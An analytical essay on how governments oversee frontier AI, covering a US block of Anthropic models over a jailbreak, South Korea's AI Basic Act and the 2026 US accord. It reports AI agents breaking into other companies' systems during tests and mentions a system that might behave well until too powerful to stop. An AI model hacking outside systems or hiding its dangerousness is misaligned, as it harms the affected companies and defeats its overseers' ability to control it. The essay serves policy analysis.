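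Anthropic argued that the trick had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could find without it. It also suspected that no company could yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so the same standard would stop nearly all new frontier models. The company had an obvious interest in making these arguments. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models if a law set out a fair and transparent process based on technical evidence.

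### Who wanted the models back

More than 100 cybersecurity experts demanded that the government reverse the order, according to Stan (2026) in *Anthropic crisis talks with Commerce over Fable 5 ban*. Many network defenders wanted to use the models to find flaws before attackers did. IBTimes UK's *Howard Lutnick Reverses Export Freeze That Locked Foreign Users Out* reports that investors and technology executives warned that the freeze gave Chinese competitors time to catch up.

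Transformer reports that Bessent and Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access. Both had taken part in the discussions that led to the block. Transformer does not give their reasons for wanting access restored, but they may have believed that Anthropic could fix the problem quickly or worried about the consequences of leaving the models off. Some officials also wanted Anthropic to admit that it could have handled the release better.

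The order also reportedly cut off part of the government, the NSA, from Mythos, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's powerful AI models*. The first users to regain access were organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) quotes Lutnick's finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for that limited release. Mythos 5 came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. This sequence makes sense if officials gave priority to the users who needed the models most, as the dependence argument predicts, but it also makes sense as a precaution, because a hundred known organizations are easier to watch than the public.

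The block lasted 18 days. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) relays a report that Lutnick lifted it after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models and deal with them. According to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 Access After Trump Administration Drops AI Controls*, Anthropic also trained a better classifier, a program that screens what a model is asked to do. The company said the classifier stopped the behavior Amazon had described in more than 99 percent of cases.

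The government restrained a supplier it needed and got a change in the product before it relented. It also extended its scrutiny to OpenAI, which said on June 26 that it would limit a preview of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners after pressure from the administration, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic moves toward deal with U.S. to lift curbs on AI models* (2026). This counts against the simple version of the dependence argument, that a government cannot restrain a supplier it needs.

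But 18 days is a short test, and the agencies and companies that lost Mythos had worked without it a few months earlier, so they could presumably manage again for a while. A government that had spent three years building its cyber defenses around one model would have found it much harder to give the same order. It is also unclear whether the new classifier was a real improvement or mainly a way for both sides to end the dispute, because Anthropic considered the original problem minor.

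### The Pentagon's dispute over terms of use

The Defense Department acted against Anthropic in March after contract talks broke down. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the department began looking for other suppliers.

The department was a large buyer trying to set terms, as the rival view says large buyers can, but its terms would have removed limits on its own conduct without making the models safer. A government facing mass protests might want domestic surveillance more than anything else an AI company could sell. If it buys only from companies that agree to provide surveillance, cautious companies lose business and permissive ones grow. The state would then have more control over AI companies, while independent scrutiny of how it uses AI could decline.

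The dispute also suggests how hard it is to give up a leading model. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, and if the report that it lost Mythos in June is right, it was still using Anthropic's best model three months after the department declared the company a risk. Mythos might simply have been better at finding software flaws than anything else the agency could buy.

Relations improved later, and by September 2 Commerce Secretary Lutnick was describing Anthropic as "back on the right side" with the administration, according to Curi (2026), in *Lutnick*. That phrase is a little worrying for oversight because it suggests that a company's treatment may depend on its relationship with the president's team, and a better relationship does not make the company's models safer.

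### Economic dependence

A government can depend on AI companies even if it uses none of their products, because their spending supports jobs and growth. If AI investment makes up a share s of the economy, grows at a rate g, and a share m of it goes to imports, its direct contribution to growth is roughly s × g × (1 − m). Imports are subtracted because a chip made in Taiwan and bought by an American company counts as American investment but not as American production. Estimates of AI's contribution to US growth therefore depend heavily on how economists count imported equipment.

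In a hypothetical economy, AI investment is 2 percent of output, half of that investment pays for imports, and a recession elsewhere subtracts 0.3 percentage points from growth.

| AI investment over the year | Contribution to growth | Growth of the whole economy |
|---|---|---|
| Rises by 40% | +0.4 points | +0.1% |
| Stays level | 0 | −0.3% |
| Falls by 25% | −0.25 points | −0.55% |

Even if AI investment only stopped growing, rather than collapsing, a year of slight growth in this economy would become a year of decline. That calculation leaves out falling share prices, which would make households with investments spend less. A finance minister facing that prospect would listen carefully to any company that said safety rules might delay its next data center.

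The sums are also large in reality. The government issued its order even though investors had recently valued Anthropic at $965 billion and the company had already filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. However, the economy was not in recession at the time.

Ordinary oversight would probably cost much less than a ban. A company that waits four weeks for test results still needs its data centers, most of which will be used for many years. Investors have more reason to fear an official withdrawing a product overnight without a clear legal basis. A government that depended on AI investment could reasonably prefer regular tests under published rules to emergency orders like June's. In a recession, though, ministers might reject even low-cost rules because they could not be sure how investors would react.

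Public ownership would strengthen the government's incentive to oversee AI companies leniently. Before the June order, senior officials had discussed how the government might take shares in large AI companies, according to Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes*. Bessent wanted to use the shares to fund Trump Accounts, investment accounts for children, while Lutnick preferred a national investment fund. OpenAI had first suggested the idea, but most of the industry disliked it, and the officials had not reached a decision.

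If the government owned a tenth of a $965 billion company, its stake would be worth $96.5 billion. A safety order that cut the company's value by a fifth would cost the government $19.3 billion on paper, nearly 2,000 times the $10 million Congress gave the federal testing center for the year. If the shares were in children's accounts, millions of parents could see the loss. Ownership might also give the government votes at company meetings and better information about the company, but these would help oversight only if officials used them that way.

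### Banks and power plants

Governments often regulate their most essential industries most closely. Every modern economy needs banks, and governments require them to hold capital. Governments also inspect banks' books and, since the 2008 crisis, have subjected large banks to tougher tests. Nuclear power plants need a license to operate, and federal inspectors work on site at American plants. Dependence gives a government a strong reason to supervise a supplier, because the government will suffer if the supplier fails.

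A government that relies on a supplier can usually inspect it, fine it and order repairs, but may be unable to shut it down. In 2008 governments could not let all their failing banks close, so they rescued many of them and tightened the rules afterwards. Germany, by contrast, could phase out nuclear power after Fukushima partly because it had other kinds of power plants.

Depending on a frontier AI model for crisis response would seriously limit a government's ability to restrain it. Testing a dangerous model is valuable largely because someone might keep it off the market. If it is widely known that the government cannot do without the model, the developer has less reason to fix the problems testers find. Testing before release avoids some of this difficulty because nobody depends on the model yet. Governments therefore have the most freedom to restrain a model before they adopt it.

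Another weakness of the comparison with banks and power plants is that their regulators have legal powers and a large permanent staff, and many of their rules came after disasters. Britain's dependence on its banks did not make its supervisors strict before Northern Rock failed. An AI testing office that companies can ignore will not become strict simply because the government starts to rely on those companies.

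### Suppliers, switching and skill

How easily a government could manage without its AI supplier will probably determine whether dependence leads to leniency or to supervision. In a hypothetical country where people are already protesting, a benefits office receives 200,000 claims a month during a wave of layoffs. Its staff can process 50,000, and an AI system handles the rest. If the government suspends the system, 150,000 claims go unprocessed each month. About 75,000 families wait for their money if a replacement takes two weeks, and 900,000 if it takes six months. A minister might accept the shorter delay for the sake of safety but would be very reluctant to accept the longer one.

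Having several suppliers shortens the delay if the office has kept its records in a format another system can read and has tested the alternative in advance. A contract can require both, and these terms are much cheaper to negotiate before a crisis, when the supplier still wants the sale.

Having more AI suppliers does not reduce risk if they all share the same fault. The government could have replaced Fable with another company's model in June, but Anthropic claimed that rival models could find the same software flaws and that every safeguard in the industry was vulnerable to some jailbreaks. If that was true, switching would not have removed the risk, and the government would have had to accept the danger or restrain the whole industry. Restraining the industry would have been far more disruptive than blocking one company.

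Expertise inside the government matters partly because it lets officials judge a supplier's claims. In June they learned about the weakness in Fable from Amazon, which had invested in Anthropic and also sells AI services. Amazon may have been right, but a government that cannot check such a warning depends on one company to tell it when to restrain another. *Exporting the surveillance state via trade in AI*, a summary of earlier work by Beraja and his coauthors, reports that autocracies and weak democracies with little AI investment of their own were especially likely to buy Chinese systems. Countries that cannot build the technology may have less choice about which supplier's terms they accept.

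Unrest would tend to deepen a government's dependence on AI if it caught the government unprepared. An office with a growing backlog of claims has no time to compare suppliers, so it may sign a long contract with whichever company can start soonest. It may also hire fewer staff, as Chinese police forces did after buying AI. By the time testers found a problem with the system, few employees might remember how to process a claim without it.

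## AI laws passed in times of turmoil

Turmoil can also lead to new oversight. South Korea's National Assembly passed one of the world's first comprehensive AI laws about three weeks after the president tried to impose martial law. In 2026 the White House obtained safety pledges from six technology companies after AI agents broke into outside companies during tests. These cases count against the claim only if the turmoil helped bring about the measures, or at least did not stop them, and the measures apply to the companies that build frontier AI.

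### Disasters and drafted bills

The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how oil spills, earthquakes and nuclear accidents change what governments work on. In *After Disaster* (1997), he described a focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and either does harm or suggests worse harm to come. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and officials and the public learn of the event at about the same time. Officials therefore have little chance to settle on a reassuring account before critics offer a competing one.

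After a disaster, legislators know that something went wrong but often not what to do about it. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why bills that already exist have an advantage. Kingdon argued that the problems officials take seriously, the proposals specialists have worked out, and political conditions such as the public mood and who holds office usually develop separately. A policy window is a short period when all three line up, and advocates who have a proposal ready can use it. For example, Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s before the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in March 1989, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990.

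Suppose public attention to an accident halves every two months. If a bill needs three more months of work, about 35 percent of the original attention will remain at the final vote, and if it needs a year, less than 2 percent will.

The US Congress seems to rely on crises to pass major laws more than it used to. R Street Institute's *Crisis Government* finds that responses to crises made up less than a tenth of major federal laws from 1951 to 2000 and about a third from 2001 to 2020. The classification involves some judgment, and the count leaves out crises that produced no law, so it cannot show how often a crisis leads to one. The essay also finds that in this century's biggest crises, Congress gave money and broad discretion to appointed officials, such as the Treasury secretary. A similar emergency law for AI might let a cabinet member block a model without adding any staff to test models.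 Dodd-Frank, which did create lasting institutions, became law 21 months after the bank rescue.

### South Korea in December 2024

South Korea's AI Basic Act was well advanced when the martial law crisis began. Legislators had introduced an earlier version in the previous National Assembly. In the new Assembly, a committee merged 19 bills into one and unanimously approved it a week before the declaration of martial law, according to Yulchon's *The National Assembly Passed the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

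| Date in 2024 | AI Basic Act | Political crisis |
|---|---|---|
| November 26 | The science committee approves the merged bill | |
| December 3–4 | | President Yoon Suk Yeol declares martial law, and the Assembly votes it down within hours |
| December 14 | | The Assembly impeaches Yoon, and Prime Minister Han Duck-soo becomes acting president |
| December 17 | The judiciary committee approves the bill | |
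| December 26 | The Assembly passes it | |
| December 27 | | The Assembly impeaches Han |

Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act* reports that the final vote was 260 to 1, with three abstentions. The Assembly also repealed a law on how companies sell mobile phones that day. Legislators were evidently still handling ordinary business, including AI, during a constitutional crisis.

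The passage of South Korea's AI Basic Act is good evidence that severe turmoil need not stop an AI law, but the bill had unusual advantages. Every party supported it, according to Andrews in *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, and the remaining disputes had mostly concerned which ministry would enforce it and how far regulation should go. A bill that divided the parties might well have stalled. The Act was also on the agenda before the crisis began, as the European Union's Climate Law was before its own crisis.

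There is also little sign that martial law helped the bill. A more likely focusing event is the scandal earlier in 2024 over users of the messaging app Telegram who made sexually explicit AI images, mostly of underage girls. The police were midway through a seven-month crackdown on such images when the Assembly voted. The act's requirement to label AI-generated content responds to that scandal much more directly than its duties for frontier developers do.

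The crisis may have done more harm after the vote. The science ministry had promised draft regulations by the end of June 2025 but published them on September 8 (Lee, 2026, *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Yoon's removal had led to an early presidential election on June 3 and a change of government. The election is a plausible cause of the delay, though large regulations often run late even in calm years.

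### The Korean act in force

The act took effect on January 22, 2026. Article 32 requires developers of the most powerful systems to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, to monitor and respond to accidents, and to report the results to the science minister. As 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, explains, a system falls under these duties only if it meets three conditions at once:

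- Its developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations in total to train it.
- It uses the most advanced AI technology.
- It could have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

The first condition concerns the total amount of calculation, not its speed. If 25,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, they reach 10²⁶ in about 116 days. Min writes in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* that the threshold is ten times the European Union's.

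The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reports that when the act took effect, the government believed no model in the world met all three conditions. The safety duties therefore applied to nobody at first. Some American models had probably met the first condition, so the other two may have excluded them. Korean officials called the duties a world first, although the European Union's rules for the most capable general-purpose models had applied since August 2025.

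Enforcement is also light. The ministry can fine a company only after the company has ignored an order to correct the problem, and the maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), which a frontier developer could treat as a minor expense. For at least the first year, the ministry will investigate or fine companies only in exceptional cases, such as a death or a serious violation of human rights, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, AI기본법 시행 임박…"AI 산업 진흥·신뢰 우선* (2026).

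Two months after the act took effect, the ministry set up a group to revise it. One proposal was to base the safety duties on actual risk instead of computing power, according to ZDNet Korea's *시행 두 달만 재정비 나선 AI기본법…배포자·딥페이크·안전성 등 '수술대'* (2026). The duties could then cover dangerous models that took less computing power to train. But the change would also require officials who can judge how dangerous a model is, whereas almost anyone can compare a developer's computing figure with a threshold.

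The crisis does not appear to have caused the act's weaknesses. Lawmakers describe 80 to 90 percent of it as industrial promotion, and its supporters had wanted a law that would not slow Korean companies down. Still, the act gives the ministry a legal basis, a reporting duty it can extend and an AI Safety Institute written into law. The American testing center had none of these in 2026. If a serious accident made Koreans demand stricter oversight, legislators would only have to amend an existing law.

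### The American response to the agent incidents

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests. The disclosures resembled a focusing event in that they were sudden and suggested worse to come. But the direct victims were companies, and no town or group of families had suffered a loss that a politician could point to.

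In August, members of Congress began asking why the federal testing center had stopped publishing its reports, according to the Associated Press. On September 29, President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document promises "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by each company's board, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Hindustan Times reports that the companies also said they would work to keep their AI tools from hacking into systems "in unintended ways", wording that suggests the incidents shaped the accord.

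Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it. On the day of the signing, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Five days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office help lead it, as does the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The force has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities and recommend federal action, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Counting from the announcement, that gives it until February 1, 2027. It will also review how companies report hacks and other AI incidents, and how the government could respond better under its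 existing powers. The force could be useful, since its members can reach the president and the testing center's staff mostly could not. But its stated purpose is to keep America in the lead, and Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high".

The states had already gone further. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and protects employees who report dangers. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires them to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers began registering under it in November 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois had passed narrower laws, one in 2024 on the use of AI in hiring and one in 2025 against AI therapy.

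| Measure | Type | Under way before the incidents? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Binding duties for frontier developers | Yes, in force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding duties for frontier developers | Yes, signed in December 2025 |
| Illinois laws on hiring and therapy | Binding duties for particular uses | Yes, both in force |
| House bill on the federal testing center | Legal status for an existing office | Yes, a committee had approved it in June 2026 |
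| Congressional questions about the center | Inquiry | No |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledges | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | New office | No |

All the binding duties in the table predate the incidents. As of mid-November, the incidents had led only to promises, a temporary task force and some questions from Congress at the federal level.

Kingdon's account fits this outcome fairly well. The incidents made the problem hard to ignore, and at least one federal bill was ready. But the political conditions were missing, because a president who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" would have had to sign any law imposing new duties. Kingdon also observed that a policy window can close because people think the government has dealt with the problem. The accord may have that effect, though the investigations that incoming committee chairs have promised could keep attention on the subject.

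The California law shows that legislators do not always need a disaster to act. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, and SB 53 followed after a year of negotiation and expert advice, without any comparable AI accident.

Australia responded to a similar incident with a plan for binding rules. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that AI agents had broken into government websites. The government judged that it had received too little information, and by mid-November it had announced plans for mandatory incident reports, independent evaluations of frontier AI and a new regulator, according to 김. The plans do not yet have a timetable or define which companies they would cover. But they suggest that the mild American response had more to do with who was in office than with the type of accident.

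### Where the attention went

Legislators can give AI a great deal of attention but frontier models very little. *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026) reports that South Korean legislators proposed 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, nearly five times the monthly rate of the previous Assembly. In response, the government decided in November to amend existing laws where possible and write fewer new ones. Companies' questions also concentrated on other parts of the act. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026) reports that 212 of the 461 online queries to the act's support desk by late September concerned transparency duties such as labeling. This is unsurprising, since thousands of companies are affected by the labeling rules and none by the frontier rules.

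In the United States, voters have had the most effect on policy about harms close to home. Data centers raise fears about electricity bills, and in November local voters limited them in nearly every measure on the ballot. Concern for children's safety has also led to binding rules. California passed a law on companion chatbots in October 2025, after parents had sued over the suicides of teenagers who confided in chatbots. The Illinois hiring law addresses jobs, but it deals more with discrimination and notice to workers than with layoffs.

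The accord, by contrast, addresses what frontier models might do by themselves, but attention to the agent incidents produced only promises. The enforceable limits came from anger over power bills and cover another subject. One likely reason is that households can see their electricity bills and residents can vote on a local data center. Few voters can tell whether an audit of a frontier model was thorough, so a politician gains little by insisting on one.

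### Using unrest to win a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, an article in the journal Philosophy of AI, the philosophers Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred argue that anger over automation and jobs could win an enforceable international ban on frontier AI research. Voters have so far neglected this kind of policy. Sterri and Skjelbred assume that such research threatens human survival and ask how anyone could build enough support to stop it.

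Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne worry that preventing small AI accidents could increase the danger of a large one. Small accidents might frighten the public into supporting a ban, so it might be better to let some happen and use them. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that letting people come to serious harm for an uncertain future benefit is hard to justify. They also expect companies to describe each accident as a technical fault that engineers can fix. And a really dangerous system might behave well until it was too powerful to stop, in which case there would be no useful warning.

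The American response in 2026 supports the second objection. AI agents broke into real companies, and the government accepted the companies' promises to prevent it from happening again.

Sterri and Skjelbred think job losses would be harder to dismiss and would bring in unions, small businesses and others who take no interest in AI safety. But the losses would have to come fast. If AI replaced workers gradually, some would find new jobs, others would blame themselves for failing to retrain, and governments could calm the rest with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred argue that workers "need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," so in the short run, people who want a ban might have to support faster automation and oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

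### Whether workers would demand this ban

Earlier shocks give little hope for an international labor movement. Robots and Chinese imports moved Western European regions toward nationalist parties, which are unlikely to push for a global treaty. The workers in Golin and Rauh's survey became more interested in unions, but they also wanted more redistribution, which a government can offer without restricting AI research.

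A faster shock might provoke a different reaction, as Sterri and Skjelbred say. None of the earlier shocks put millions of people in dozens of countries out of work within a year or two. But a fast shock would not necessarily give workers in different countries the same interests. A country whose workers had lost call-center jobs to American software might want to tax that software, build its own, or both.

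Workers lose their jobs when companies use AI, not when laboratories study it, so a labor movement would naturally demand limits on replacing staff. Sterri and Skjelbred consider a ban on deployment alone dangerous, because research would continue and a later government might release much stronger systems all at once. Their strategy therefore needs a movement angry about layoffs to insist on a ban on research, although a ban on layoffs would satisfy most of its members. Someone would have to persuade union leaders that only a research ban would last, though they might accept that argument.

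A revolt may also come too late. Critics say AI could become dangerous before it replaces enough workers to cause one. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will pay for stronger models only if earlier ones make money, so widespread automation should come first. By late 2026, however, agents had already hacked companies, while the large wave of layoffs had yet to appear. Those incidents were far from a threat to human survival, so Sterri and Skjelbred could still be right, but investors were clearly willing to fund very capable models well before most of the economy had adopted them.

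### Enforcing a ban

Sterri and Skjelbred call the ban enforceable but say little about how inspectors would enforce it. They recognize that support would have to last for years after the ban was signed. That looks difficult if the support came from anger over job losses, because a successful ban would slow those losses and the anger would fade just as the profit from breaking the ban grew.

Detection would probably become harder too. Training a frontier model currently takes a large data center that uses a lot of power, which is hard to hide. Suppose a treaty bans training any model as capable as one that now needs 25,000 chips for 116 days, and better methods halve the computing power required each year. After five years, about 780 chips could train such a model in the same time. Inspectors would then have to watch far more buildings, or governments would have to control the sale of chips.

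Governments do not seem ready to sign either. Clayton thinks the leading country must not lose its place. In *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지*, 박 (2026) reports that South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued in September 2026 that a country trying to catch up has even less reason to slow down than one that is ahead. He wants good safeguards against risk but no slowdown. Mass unemployment could change both governments' positions, though each would still want proof that the other had stopped.

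A ban would require more of what Mann calls infrastructural power than almost any other oversight policy. States would need inspectors, technical staff, intelligence and enough legitimacy to keep a profitable technology off the market for decades. The strategy relies on unrest to create the political will for a ban. If unrest also reduced those resources, governments might announce a ban they could not carry out. Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge a version of this risk when they warn that rapid unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power, make international cooperation less likely, give more skilled people a motive to misuse AI and raise the danger of war.

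### The ethics of letting people lose their jobs

Sterri and Skjelbred admit that their strategy is ethically dubious but think it is better than allowing accidents. Society generally lets firms replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, because automation has made almost everyone richer in the long run. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore consider harm to workers through automation a more acceptable kind of harm.

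This defense fits a factory owner better than someone who wants a ban. The owner can say that the machines will eventually benefit most people, perhaps including the workers' children. A campaigner who speeds up automation to stop AI progress intends to cut short many of those later benefits. The campaigner would have to justify the job losses by arguing that they might help prevent a catastrophe, the same kind of justification that Sterri and Skjelbred find doubtful in the case of accidents. Opposing a basic income is even harder to defend, because it removes help from people whose suffering the campaigner is counting on. Someone who thinks extinction is likely may accept even that, but only if the strategy has a good chance of working.

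A milder version avoids most of this. Advocates of a ban could support generous help for displaced workers, and campaign for the ban if large layoffs came anyway. Sterri and Skjelbred would object that such help might prevent the anger from reaching the necessary level. Their own version needs some AI safety advocates to speed up automation while others organize the people it puts out of work, and they concede that it might fail if the public found out. Unions that discovered the plan would have good reason to treat both groups as opponents.
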